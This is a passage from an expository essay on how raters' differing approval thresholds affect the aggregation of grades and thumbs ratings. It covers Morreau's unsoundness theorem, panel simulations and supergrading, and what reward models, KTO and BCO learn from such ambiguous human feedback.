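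They concede that no direct, practical experiment has tested whether voters share such a language. Their evidence is circumstantial and comes mostly from experiments held alongside French elections. Voters used each grade about as often in one experiment as in the next. They gave higher grades in party primaries than in elections with candidates from across the political spectrum, and they rarely used only the highest and lowest grades.

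Stable frequencies show that groups of voters resemble each other, but not that individual voters do. If half of every electorate graded strictly and half graded leniently, the frequencies would be just as stable.

A better test comes from a 2011 Socialist Party primary in Alfortville, near Paris, where 284 voters both graded six candidates and approved or disapproved of each. A third of voters started approving at "Good", a quarter at "Very Good" and about a fifth at "Acceptable", so at least one of the two scales lacked a common meaning. The data can't show which. Balinski and Laraki hold that one person's approval can mean something quite different from another's, but voters could instead have agreed on what approval meant and differed on what the grades meant.

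These differences mostly cancelled out in the totals. For François Hollande, 87.3% of voters approved and 87.0% gave a grade of "Good" or better. The largest gap for any candidate was about five percentage points.

A clear question can remove some of the ambiguity. In a French poll in March 2007, 49% of people said Ségolène Royal would be a good president, 53% said they could vote for her, and 36% said they wanted her to win. Balinski and Laraki conclude that voters who are asked no question will supply their own. The same may be true of chatbot users, since a thumbs-up button usually comes without a question.

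In *Grading in Groups*, Morreau doubts that media coverage and campaign debates would give a large, diverse electorate the same thresholds. He is more hopeful about juries and expert panels, which can discuss difficult cases and hold calibration meetings. Developers can train paid annotators in much the same way, but chatbot users are more like an electorate.

### Jack and Jill

Morreau shows how different thresholds can mislead an employer choosing between two job candidates. Jack and Jill each took two tests, one graded by Mr Easy and the other by Ms Measly. Easy gives a B for scores as low as 60%. Measly requires at least 85% for a B and may give a D for scores up to 65%.

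| Candidate | Easy's test | Measly's test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, B | 88%, B | 75.5% |
| Jill | 89%, B | 64%, D | 76.5% |

Jill has the higher average score, but an employer who sees only the grades would choose Jack, who has two Bs against her B and D. Her advantage doesn't depend on averaging, because her better and worse scores are each higher than Jack's.

Morreau knew of no study of how often such mistakes happen. The example shows that they can happen even when the thresholds are plausible and nobody has graded carelessly.

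### Grading rules and soundness

To find out when such mistakes are impossible, Morreau defines a grading rule as a procedure that ranks items using every rater's grade for each item. A merit function ranks them using the raters' underlying views of merit, for example by averaging those views. The employer wants the two rankings to match but sees only the grades.

A grading rule is sound if its ranking agrees with the merit function's for every set of merits that could have produced the grades. Whenever the rule ranks one item above another or ties them, the merit function must do the same.

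Whether combining grades is sound depends on what we know about the raters' thresholds. If we know that Easy and Measly use the same thresholds, Jack's B from Easy must represent a higher score than Jill's D from Measly. We can then rule out the scores in the table, which we can't do if the thresholds could lie anywhere.

### The unsoundness theorem

Morreau's theorem places four conditions on the grading rule. Two of them concern a set S, which contains at least three of the items:

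- **Ordinally unrestricted domain:** the rule can handle any combination of rankings of the items in S, including ties.
- **Completeness:** the rule compares every pair of items.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every rater gives x a higher grade than y, the rule ranks x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no rater whose preference between two items in S the rule always follows.

The merit function must meet one condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. Its ranking of x and y can depend only on how good the raters think x and y are.

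Morreau's theorem applies when there are finitely many items and each rater's thresholds could lie anywhere, independently of the other raters' thresholds. In that case, no grading rule that meets the four conditions is sound with respect to any merit function that meets independence. Morreau also assumes that merit has no highest or lowest level and that there is always another level between any two. He expects that weaker assumptions would be enough.

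The proof has three steps:

1. If the thresholds could lie anywhere, grades reveal only how each rater ranks the items. A rater who gives three answers 5, 4 and 3 might hold exactly the same views as one who gives them 5, 2 and 1.
2. If the grading rule were sound, all the merits that fit a set of grades would have to produce the same collective ranking. We could therefore work out the collective ranking from the raters' individual rankings alone.
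3. This would give us a way of combining rankings that meets Arrow's conditions, which Arrow proved to be impossible.

Morreau compares this to Sen's result about well-being, where information is lost because we can't compare well-being between people. With grades, it is lost because we don't know how people use words. That may be easier to fix, at least in part, since a panel can agree on definitions and examples.

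A sound rule for combining grades is possible when the raters' thresholds are known and shared. Morreau gives an example with two raters who use only the grades A, C and F. An A means a merit of at least 0.8, a C means 0.4 to 0.6, and an F means less than 0.2. If the raters give the same grade, the item keeps it, and if they differ, it gets the grade halfway between. For instance, an A and a C make a B, which covers merits from 0.6 to 0.8.

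The average merit always falls within the range of the combined grade, so the rule is consistent with averaging the merits and converting the result to a grade. But this only works because no merit here falls between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, where the merits of real answers would often fall.

The theorem does not cover most real cases, in which the raters' thresholds are partly known. Morreau expects that sound rules sometimes exist for these cases too, for example when one rater's B always corresponds to another's C.

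### Whether the theorem covers binary labels

Raters need at least three labels to put three items in a strict order. Thumbs ratings have only two, so they can't meet the domain condition, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. It can apply to a five-point scale, but only if every rater grades every answer, which chatbot users don't do.

A simpler argument shows that binary labels still can't guarantee soundness when thresholds are unknown. Suppose every rater approves both A and B. They might all think A is much better, or all think B is. A complete rule has to choose A, choose B or declare a tie, and a sound rule has to be right whatever the raters think. A rule can be both only if the merit function ranks A and B the same way in every case.

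But weak Pareto requires A to win if everyone approves only A, and B to win if everyone approves only B. For the rule to be sound, the merit function would have to rank the winner first in each case, so its ranking can't always be the same.

The argument also works for longer scales if raters can give both answers the same grade. It assumes that a tie means the rater considers the two answers equally good. If a tie can also mean "undecided", a developer can avoid false rankings by putting one answer ahead only when every rater gave it a higher grade. However, this would leave many pairs undecided.

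### Counting approvals with different thresholds

Lyon and Morreau describe two fictional experts who judge how likely two threats are. Mr Queasy starts saying "good chance" at a probability of 0.35, and Ms Breezy starts at 0.6. If we treat "good chance" as approval, we can count their judgements like thumbs ratings.

| Threat | Queasy's estimate | Breezy's estimate | "Good chance" judgements | Average estimate |
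|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.36 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.485 |
| y | 0.62 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.495 |

Counting approvals ranks x first, although y has the higher average. As with Jill's scores, the higher of y's two estimates is above the higher of x's, and the lower of y's is above the lower of x's. The count is misleading because Queasy's 0.36 counts as an approval and Breezy's 0.37 does not.

### Why a shared threshold is not enough

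Giving everyone the same threshold would fix this example but would not make approval counts reliable in general. Suppose two raters both approve answers with a merit of at least 0.5.

| Answer | First rater's view | Second rater's view | Approvals | Average merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2 | 0.51 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.745 |

P gets more approvals even though Q has a much higher average merit, because a thumbs-up doesn't record how far an answer exceeds the threshold. Better guidelines could make the raters' thresholds more similar, but they can't recover this information. A longer scale, or a direct comparison of P and Q, could recover some of it.

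The error here (0.235) is far larger than the error caused by Queasy and Breezy's different thresholds (0.01). These examples show that agreeing on a threshold is not always the most valuable improvement. They don't show that shared thresholds are worse, because other numbers could reverse the result.

With a shared threshold, approval counts never contradict the average if every rater finds every answer clearly good or clearly bad. For two raters, every merit would have to be above 2/3 or below 1/3, and for ten raters, above 10/11 or below 1/11. Few sets of AI answers are likely to meet this condition.

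### Whether soundness asks too much

Lyon and Morreau argue that soundness is too demanding for most purposes. A panel that evaluates research proposals should do a good job, but it need not make perfect use of its members' knowledge. Rankings that contradict the panel's views may do little harm if they are uncommon.

A simple calculation supports combining grades from raters who share a threshold. Suppose two raters each approve an answer when they judge its merit to be above 0.5, and their judgments are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If one answer gets exactly one more approval than another, its average merit is lower in 1 case out of 24, about 4%. Ties are a more common problem, since three in eight pairs of answers get the same number of approvals and can't be ranked.

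An unsound rule might be wrong once in 24 cases or half the time, and its mistakes might lose 0.01 or 0.235 of merit. A developer therefore can't tell whether a rule is good enough just from knowing that it is unsound. For this reason, Lyon and Morreau drop the soundness requirement and use simulations to measure how often panels with different thresholds choose the right items. They also test Morreau's earlier suggestion that strict and lenient graders might cancel each other out in a large group.

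## How differing thresholds can add information

If raters agree on how good an answer is but some are stricter than others about approving it, the share who approve can show how good it is, even though each rater gives only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### What the share of approvals measures

Suppose that every rater sees the same merit, u, in an answer and approves it if u is at or above the rater's own threshold, t. Let F(x) be the share of raters whose threshold is x or lower. Then

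share who approve = P(t ≤ u) = F(u).

A better answer meets at least as many raters' thresholds as a worse one, so the share of raters who approve never falls as merit rises. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, F(u) equals u, and the share who approve equals the answer's merit. The table compares such a group with one whose members all use a threshold of 0.5.

| Merit | Approval with evenly spread thresholds | Approval with a shared threshold of 0.5 |
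|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% |

The group with a shared threshold can't tell the answers at 0.6 and 0.9 apart, however many raters it has. The group with varied thresholds can, because 30% of its members have a threshold between those values.

Real thresholds may not cover the scale evenly. If people who rate AI answers set their thresholds as high as most of Barbaro and Kurella's French voters did, approval shares would differ between good and excellent answers but barely between poor and terrible ones.

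Noise can have a similar effect to differing thresholds, but only near the threshold. If everyone uses a threshold of 0.5 and their judgements vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 84% approve an answer at 0.6. Almost everyone approves answers at 0.8 and 0.9, so they remain nearly tied.

Differing thresholds can also help when raters disagree about merit. In the earlier example, both raters judged answer P's merit to be 0.51, while one judged Q's to be 1.0 and the other 0.49, and P ranked first under a shared threshold. If many raters held these two views in equal numbers, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 within each group, the share approving each answer would equal its average merit, which is 51% for P and 74.5% for Q.

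### How many raters this takes

An approval share from a few raters is a rough estimate. If the true share is p and n randomly chosen raters judge the answer, the typical error (one standard deviation) is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

The table applies this to the answers at 0.6 and 0.9, with evenly spread thresholds. It also shows how often the better answer gets more approvals when the same raters judge both answers and when different raters judge each one.

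| Raters per answer | Typical error at 60% | Typical error at 90% | Right order, different raters | Right order, same raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 30 points | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 22 points | 13 points | 79% | 83% |
| 50 | 7 points | 4 points | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the same raters judge both answers without noise, the better answer always wins or ties, because anyone who approves the worse answer also approves the better one. If different raters judge each answer, the worse one wins about 6% of the time, whether each answer has one rater or five.

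Spreading the thresholds makes it harder to separate answers just above a particular standard from those just below it. If raters share a threshold of 0.5, one noise-free rater is enough to separate answers at 0.45 and 0.55 every time. Five raters with evenly spread thresholds separate them only 41% of the time, and it takes about 50 to do so reliably. A developer who only needs to know whether answers meet a particular standard should therefore give every rater that standard.

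### Lyon and Morreau's simulation

To test whether a panel needs shared thresholds, Lyon and Morreau simulated experts who had to pick the ten most probable of 100 events. Probability stands in for merit here. The events' true probabilities followed a bell curve with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points, cut off at 0% and 100%. Each expert's private estimate had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points.

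The experts turned their estimates into grades on a scale with two to ten grades. Each event received the panel's median grade. The panel chose ten events from the top grade down, picking at random among tied events when there wasn't room for all of them. Its score was the percentage of the true top ten that it found. Lyon and Morreau compared three kinds of panel.

| Panel | Thresholds |
|---|---|
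| Symmetric consensus | everyone shares evenly spaced thresholds, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for five grades |
| Random interpretations | each expert has a different set, drawn at random |
| Random consensus | everyone shares one set, drawn at random |

The random consensus represents a group that settles on a common standard that may not suit the task, perhaps because one member dominates the discussion.

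With two grades, both random panels did better than the symmetric one. With three, the panel with random interpretations did best. With more grades, that panel performed about as well as the symmetric one, and the random consensus was clearly worse than both. Adding grades beyond about five helped much less. No panel did better than averaging the experts' precise estimates.

Lyon and Morreau tentatively suggest that an organiser who wants a fairly good panel at little expense should recruit five to ten people, give them a scale of about five grades, and let them interpret the grades as they like.

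### Why the panel with random thresholds did well

The symmetric panel does poorly with two grades because its only threshold is 50%, and about half of the events lie above it. The table shows roughly how many events would reach the top grade if the panel made no errors, and how many of the true top ten it would find by choosing among those events at random.

| Grades | Top grade starts at | Events with the top grade | True top ten found |
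|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 67% | 27 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 75% | 17 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 80% | 12 | 8.2 |

With five grades, the top grade happens to fit the task almost exactly, which may be why further grades add little.

Lyon and Morreau suggest that a group with different thresholds does well because it draws more distinctions than any one member. The full set of labels does contain more distinctions, but the median loses most of them. Suppose three experts have thresholds of 30%, 50% and 90% for calling an event "likely". An event at 60% gets two "likely" labels and an event at 95% gets three, but both have a median of "likely". With an odd number of experts and no noise, the panel's median label always matches the label from one person whose thresholds are the medians of the members' thresholds.

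Averaging out is a better explanation. One expert's random thresholds may be very unevenly spaced, but the medians of several experts' thresholds usually fall close to even spacing, so the panel behaves much like the symmetric one. With two grades, the median threshold also varies from panel to panel. When it is well above 50%, the panel finds many more of the top events, and this gain outweighs the loss when it is below. In a very large panel, the median threshold would settle near 50% and the advantage would fade.

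The simulation therefore shows that differing thresholds do not necessarily cause much harm when a developer uses medians. The developer has to keep the share of approvals to gain information from the differences.

### Where the result changes

Lyon and Morreau varied their assumptions to see whether the pattern held.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Less accurate experts | same pattern, with lower scores |
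| Larger or smaller panel | slightly better or slightly worse scores |
| Experts become less accurate as the number of grades rises | similar pattern |
| Average probability of 20% | similar pattern, but more volatile |
| Average probability of 80% | all three panels do similarly and comparatively poorly |
| Probabilities and errors based on real forecasts | the symmetric panel always does at least as well as random interpretations |

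The panels struggled when most of the events were probable, because too many events received the top grades. The same could happen when a developer wants to find the best answers from a strong chatbot whose answers are mostly good.

For the last test, Lyon and Morreau used a project in which hundreds of people forecast geopolitical events. They treated the average forecast of the 100 best-calibrated participants as each event's true probability, and estimated the typical individual error at about 12 points. This version had the most realistic inputs, and differing thresholds offered no advantage in it.

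The number of items to choose matters too. Lyon and Morreau report the philosopher Luc Bovens's analysis of panels with two grades, which suggests that the symmetric consensus beats the random consensus when the panel has to choose many more than ten events.

*How common standards can diminish collective intelligence* (Morreau and Lyon, 2016) simulates three physicians looking for the most probable of 30 disorders by grading each as low, medium or high. When nearly all the disorders were improbable, shared thresholds of 25% and 50% worked best and those of 50% and 75% worst. When several disorders were quite probable, the order reversed. In both cases, random thresholds did better than the worst shared standard but not as well as the best one. A developer who knows roughly how good the answers are can therefore gain by choosing a suitable standard for all raters.

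### Ranking oxen by combining labels

In *Supergrading*, Morreau (2019) proposes a method that keeps every distinction the raters make. Suppose three people at a fair call each ox heavy or light. One calls an ox heavy if it weighs at least 500 kilos, another if it weighs at least 750, and the third if it weighs at least 1,000. Each applies their own standard correctly.

| Ox | Weight | Threshold 500 | Threshold 750 | Threshold 1,000 |
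|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1,125 kilos | heavy | heavy | heavy |
| X | 875 kilos | heavy | heavy | light |
| Y | 625 kilos | heavy | light | light |
| Z | 375 kilos | light | light | light |

Each rater can sort the oxen into only two classes, but together they rank all four correctly. Morreau calls each row of labels a supergrade. One ox's supergrade is higher than another's if no rater gave the first ox a lower label and at least one gave it a higher label.

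This rule requires knowing only that each person ranks "heavy" above "light", not where their thresholds are. The raters don't need to share a scale, so one of them could use scores from 1 to 10. With two labels and no mistakes, supergrading gives the same ranking as counting approvals.

This is compatible with the unsoundness theorem because Morreau makes a stronger assumption here, that the raters' labels are all accurate about one true weight. The theorem allows raters to have different views of merit.

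Morreau also compares this group with three more discerning people who all use the same three grades. Each of them can sort the oxen into three classes, but as a group they still distinguish only three. Their top class contains both W and X, so they have only an even chance of picking W, the heaviest ox. The less discerning group, whose members have different thresholds, always picks W.

### What mistakes do to supergrades

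An ox that weighs 990 kilos may look like 960 from one angle and 1,020 from another. A rater with a threshold of 1,000 will sometimes call it heavy and sometimes light. Morreau's guarantee holds only if every impression a rater might get of an ox falls on the same side of that rater's threshold. Adding raters with new thresholds makes finer distinctions possible, but also makes an ox more likely to be close to somebody's threshold.

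Mistakes can also produce conflicting labels. Suppose the person with the 1,000-kilo threshold calls an ox heavy and the person with the 500-kilo threshold calls it light. At least one must be wrong, but a developer who doesn't know their thresholds can't tell. If the first person calls another ox light and the second calls it heavy, neither ox has the higher supergrade. Counting approvals would produce a tie, which is less informative but still usable.

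Morreau's remedy is to have several people who share a threshold judge each ox and to take their median label, which removes most individual mistakes. The group then combines the medians from different thresholds. *Democracy without Enlightenment* (Morreau, 2020) identifies conditions on people's competence under which median grades are likely to be right. However, the remedy makes the method less appealing, because the organiser has to know which people share a threshold.

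The organiser can get around this by assigning the thresholds. Morreau gives the example of doctors who grade the severity of a bowel disease from videos as normal, mild, moderate or severe. One doctor could decide only whether a case is worse than normal, a second whether it is worse than mild, and a third whether it is worse than moderate. Their three answers together give the full grade.

A developer could divide the grading of AI answers in the same way. One annotator would decide whether an answer is usable at all, another whether it is good enough to send without editing, and another whether an expert would be proud of it. Each decision would be easier than grading on a four-point scale. But with only one person at each threshold, a single mistake could change the grade. Morreau leaves open whether this method would grade medical videos more accurately than the alternatives, and the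 same uncertainty applies to AI answers.

### Whether AI ratings meet the conditions

Differing thresholds can make the ranking of individual answers more informative only if several people rate each answer. Paid annotation often meets this condition. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, has three to five annotators for each pair, but with so few raters, errors can still be large. An ordinary chatbot answer gets at most one user's rating, so differences in leniency only add noise.

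One rating per answer can be enough to compare whole chatbots. If a developer randomly assigns 10,000 users to each of two chatbots and each user rates one answer, both groups will have nearly the same mix of thresholds. The typical sampling error in each approval rate will be at most half a percentage point. In practice, most users don't rate answers, and those who do may differ between the chatbots.

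Random assignment matters because the share of raters who approve an answer depends on who rates it. Suppose an answer with a merit of 0.6 goes to lenient raters, whose thresholds range evenly from 0 to 0.5, while an answer with a merit of 0.9 goes to strict raters, whose thresholds range evenly from 0.5 to 1. The weaker answer gets 100% approval and the better one gets 80%. Adding more raters of the same kinds would not correct this order. Developers can assign annotators to answers at random, but users rate answers to prompts they chose themselves.

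Even with random assignment, people may hold some kinds of answers to a higher standard than others. Someone might approve medical advice only if it is nearly perfect but approve any joke that is mildly funny. A good medical answer could then get a smaller share of thumbs-ups than a mediocre joke, although two answers to the same medical question would still be ranked correctly.

*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) estimates the reviewer score at which machine-learning papers tend to be accepted. The estimates range from 4.94 for papers on chain-of-thought reasoning to 5.75 for papers on activation functions, a component of neural networks. Reviewers may use the scale differently across topics, or the papers may differ in quality, and the gap alone doesn't show which. A developer who found different approval rates for medical answers and jokes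 would face the same uncertainty.

Raters also need broadly shared criteria, because an approval share, like an average score, can hide a split between people who want different things. *A Theory of Likes* (2024) analyses a related problem with products that suit only some people. If a product's two controversial variants are equally likely, even an unlimited number of likes and dislikes helps the next customer no more than a single rating.

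Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, proves that a large enough population using approval voting will almost certainly pick the option with the highest average value, even if voters don't share tastes and set their thresholds at random. But his assumptions are demanding. In one model, every voter's value for every option is an independent draw from the same distribution. The options' averages then become nearly equal as the population grows, which is hard to reconcile with his assumption that the best option leads by a fixed margin. In another model, an approved option has the same expected value whoever approves it, which rules out some voters being consistently more lenient than others.

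"Large enough" can also mean very large. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) gives an example, using numerical scores instead of approvals, in which a population of 600,000 guarantees a nearly optimal choice with 99% probability. This bound is cautious, and far fewer people may often be enough, but it guarantees nothing for a panel of five.

### Evidence from real groups

Lyon and Morreau studied only simulated groups and called for tests with real juries, committees and panels. No such test appears to have been published, for AI ratings or anything else. There is good evidence that people's thresholds differ, but the evidence that a group can benefit from this is theoretical.

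The closest real-world evidence is about changing the rating scale, which is a different way to gain information. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) examines an online ride platform that replaced its binary ratings. Ratings under the new system explained 2.1% of the variation in a later measure of ride quality, more than four times as much as the binary ratings had. A further change that included new wording raised this to 3.7%. These figures are low partly because the measure of quality was noisy. The results suggest that a better scale can help even when nobody coordinates the raters' thresholds, but they don't show whether differences between those thresholds helped or hurt.

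A developer could test whether differing thresholds add information by using answers whose correct ranking is already known, such as summaries with different numbers of planted errors. The developer would randomly divide annotators into two groups, train one to use a common threshold and let the other use their own. Both groups would give thumbs ratings to the same answers, and the developer would check which group's approval shares ranked the answers closer to the known order. Repeating the test with panels of five and fifty, and with mostly good and mostly mixed answers, would show whether the benefit remains at panel sizes developers can afford.

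## What a reward model learns from ambiguous ratings

If enough randomly chosen raters judge an answer, the share who approve of it can track its merit. Developers rarely have many ratings of the same answer, so they train a reward model that generalises from ratings of similar answers. What its scores mean depends on who gave those ratings and on the loss, the measure of error that training minimises.

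### What pooled labels estimate

For binary labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy. The reward model gives an answer a score s, and 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. If a share p of the people who rate such answers approve of them, the average loss is

−p log(predicted chance) − (1 − p) log(1 − predicted chance).

This is lowest when the predicted chance equals p, so the score settles at

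s = log( p / (1 − p) ).

That number is the log-odds of approval, which is 0 if half of the raters approve and 1.39 if 80% do. The table shows the scores that two groups of raters would produce. All the raters agree on each answer's merit, but their approval thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the mixed group and from 0.5 to 1 in the strict group.

| Merit | Mixed group's approval | Resulting score | Strict group's approval | Resulting score |
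|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.41 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 1.10 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 2.20 | 80% | 1.39 |

Both groups' labels rank the answers in the same order, but the gaps between scores differ. Improving an answer from 0.60 to 0.75 raises its score by 0.69 with the mixed group's labels and by 1.39 with the strict group's. Developers weigh the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the same improvement would count twice as much against that penalty if the reward model were trained on the strict group's labels.

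A common loss for Likert ratings is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating. Predicting the mean rating minimises this loss, so if five raters give an answer 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the model learns to predict 3.4, a score that none of them gave. With the absolute difference as the loss, it would learn to predict the median, 5, so the developer's choice of loss determines how conflicting ratings are combined into one score.

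### When strict and lenient raters see different answers

Pooling ratings can even reverse the order of two answers. In the example below, strict and lenient raters both approve X more often than Y, but X has the lower pooled approval rate because strict raters give most of its ratings.

| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strict raters' approval | 40% | 30% |
| Lenient raters' approval | 90% | 80% |
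| Share of ratings from strict raters | 80% | 20% |
| Pooled approval | 50% | 70% |
| Score from cross-entropy | 0 | 0.85 |

The reward model scores Y higher, although each group prefers X. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Testing the model on held-out ratings would not expose the mistake, because strict raters would be just as over-represented among those for X.

This could happen if a company gives terse answers mainly to professional customers, who are hard to please, and chatty ones to everyone else. A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can correct for this by weighting both groups equally for each answer. Approval is then 65% for X and 55% for Y. The developer could also estimate each rater's leniency, as PEBS does for numerical scores.

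Some differences in raters' leniency do no harm. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which language model is best. If programmers are strict and people who ask for jokes are lenient, every answer to a coding question loses about the same amount of reward, so the chatbot can't gain by answering a coding question with a joke.

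A reward model may learn to treat a rater's strictness as a flaw in the answer. If strict programmers rate most of the answers that contain code, the model could learn to score answers lower for containing code, even when the user would welcome it. Ordinary thumbs ratings, like those used in the GPT-4o update, carry this risk because users rate answers to their own prompts.

### KTO's reference point

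Binary labels can also train a language model directly. KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, measures how much more likely training has made an answer y to a prompt x:

r = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_ref is the probability under the model it started from. The loss for one rating is

- λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z))) for a thumbs-up
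- λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − r))) for a thumbs-down

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), z is the reference point, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the two λs set the weight of each label. With β at 0.1, both weights at 1, r at 20 and z at 5, a thumbs-up has a loss of 0.18 and a thumbs-down has a loss of 0.82. Training therefore raises the probability of approved answers and lowers that of rejected ones.

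The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO, the reference point z measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point, not the rater's own standard. KTO estimates z by matching each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's answer, averaging r over these pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. It uses the same z for every rating in the batch, regardless of who gave the rating.

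Removing z lowered scores on two benchmarks by 3.6 and 4.0 points, so z is useful in training, but it doesn't adjust for the rater. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) works through the simple case of a classifier with two possible outputs, where z depends only on the classifier's predicted probability.

### KTO follows the majority

The loss also shows what KTO does when raters disagree. Holding z fixed, raising r lowers the average loss whenever

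p × λ_D > (1 − p) × λ_U.

With equal weights, KTO pushes an answer up if more than half of its raters approve and down if fewer than half do. A reward model trained with cross-entropy would settle at the log-odds of approval, but KTO keeps pushing in the same direction, with less force as the reward r moves away from the reference point z.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting KTO's weights so that the total weight of the thumbs-up is 1 to 1.5 times that of the thumbs-down. If 80% of all ratings are thumbs-up, an answer then needs an approval rate above 73% to 80%, depending on the ratio chosen, before KTO makes the model more likely to produce it. The weights correct for raters' overall leniency, but a thumbs-up from someone who approves everything still counts as much as one from someone who rarely approves.

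They don't prevent the reversal between X and Y. If both answers have the same number of ratings and the two labels have equal total weight, the cutoff is the overall approval rate of 60%. KTO would then make Y more likely and X less likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues present KTO's tendency to follow the majority as an advantage over DPO, which trains on comparisons. For example, 60% of raters might prefer answer A to answer B for a prompt, with β set to 0.1. If the starting model was more than 58 times as likely to write B as A, the optimal DPO model still writes B more often. KTO with equal weights makes A more likely relative to B. This favors the majority of ratings, which reflects what most people prefer only if the raters represent them.

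### What the tests of KTO leave open

KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, but most of its thumbs ratings were converted from comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled the winner of each comparison desirable and the loser undesirable, an assumption they call naive. Every comparison therefore yields one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, which hides any difference between lenient and strict raters. The results show that KTO can learn from binary labels, but they do not show whether it works when raters have different thresholds.

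One suggestion for numerical ratings is to treat scores above some cutoff as desirable and scores below it as undesirable. A single cutoff would treat one person's 4 the same as another's, even if the first person gives nearly everything a 4.

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes BCO, a successor to KTO. BCO uses cross-entropy with r as the score, and its reference point is halfway between the average r of approved answers and the average r of rejected ones. In the paper's tests on Anthropic's comparison data, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement, and BCO's reference point clearly improved on plain cross-entropy. Unlike KTO's reference point, BCO's depends on people's labels, but it pools everyone's labels.

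BCO also corrects for differences in approval rates between kinds of prompt. If a chatbot writes well and codes badly, most thumbs-down will come from coding prompts. BCO multiplies each thumbs-down by the odds of a thumbs-up for that kind of prompt, which is 0.25 if users approve 20% of coding answers and 4 if they approve 80% of written pieces. Approvals and disapprovals then carry equal weight within each kind of prompt. But if X and Y answer the same prompt, BCO multiplies the thumbs-down for both by the same number, and Y still scores higher than X.

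Jung and colleagues tested this correction on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave all the helpfulness scores. They counted a score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so the test had one judge and one threshold.

Researchers have since applied KTO in new settings. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that refine a whole text in steps. *ToolRec* (2026) uses it to suggest queries in assistants that run on a phone or similar device, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to feedback from running code. All three describe a reference point that is based on the model's drift and has no term for the rater.

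*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* avoids the problem of thresholds by training a separate add-on for each person, without asking for ratings. It treats the person's own past writing as approved and other people's writing as disapproved. Good reviews or headlines have much in common whoever writes them, so the method subtracts an estimate of this overlap from the disapproval. On five kinds of task, it did better than KTO and BCO at reproducing what people had written. This comparison tests how well the method matches people's own style, but they may want a chatbot to write differently from how they do.

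### Why comparisons cancel leniency

A rater who compares two answers applies the same leniency to both. If b is the amount a rater adds to every answer, the difference between A and B is

(r(A) + b) − (r(B) + b) = r(A) − r(B).

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes simple reward models in which training on comparisons amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Anything that is the same for both answers, including the rater's identity, cancels out.

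Comparing X and Y directly would fix the reversal between them. If each group's higher approval of X reflects a real preference, both groups will usually choose X, and so will any mixture of them. But a comparison only cancels leniency that a rater applies equally to every answer. A rater who is more lenient towards long answers than short ones will still favour the long answer.

### How strength labels bring thresholds back

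Many developers also ask raters how much better the winning answer is, so each rater has to decide how large a lead counts as "better" rather than "slightly better". Two raters may both see A as ahead of B by 0.3 on the merit scale. If one uses "better" for any lead above 0.2 and the other only for leads above 0.5, the first will choose "better" and the second "slightly better".

These thresholds can affect whose comparisons a developer uses. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta collected four strengths of preference for Llama 3, merged "significantly better" with "better", and discarded the two weaker grades. If the two raters above each judge 100 pairs with leads spread evenly from 0 to 1, such a rule keeps 80 comparisons from the first rater and 50 from the second. The more cautious rater then has less influence on the reward model,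 even though the two agree about every pair.

Liu, Pan and colleagues propose keeping all the grades but giving the weaker ones less than full force. They convert each grade into a number z:

| Grade for answer A | z | Lead that training aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | as large as possible |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Same | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slightly worse | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| Worse | 0 | as far behind as possible |

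The loss for a pair is

−z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

When ratings are recorded only as wins and losses, the target z is always 1 or 0, so training pushes the scores apart as hard for a narrow win as for a clear one. With "slightly better" recorded as z = 0.75, training stops widening the gap once A's score leads B's by 1.10, where the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 75% chance of winning.

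The method assumes that the average z for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. The researchers call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's report that 787 people at a fair guessed an ox's weight at 1,197 pounds on average, one pound below the true figure. Unlike the fairgoers, who all guessed in pounds, raters have no shared unit for "slightly better".

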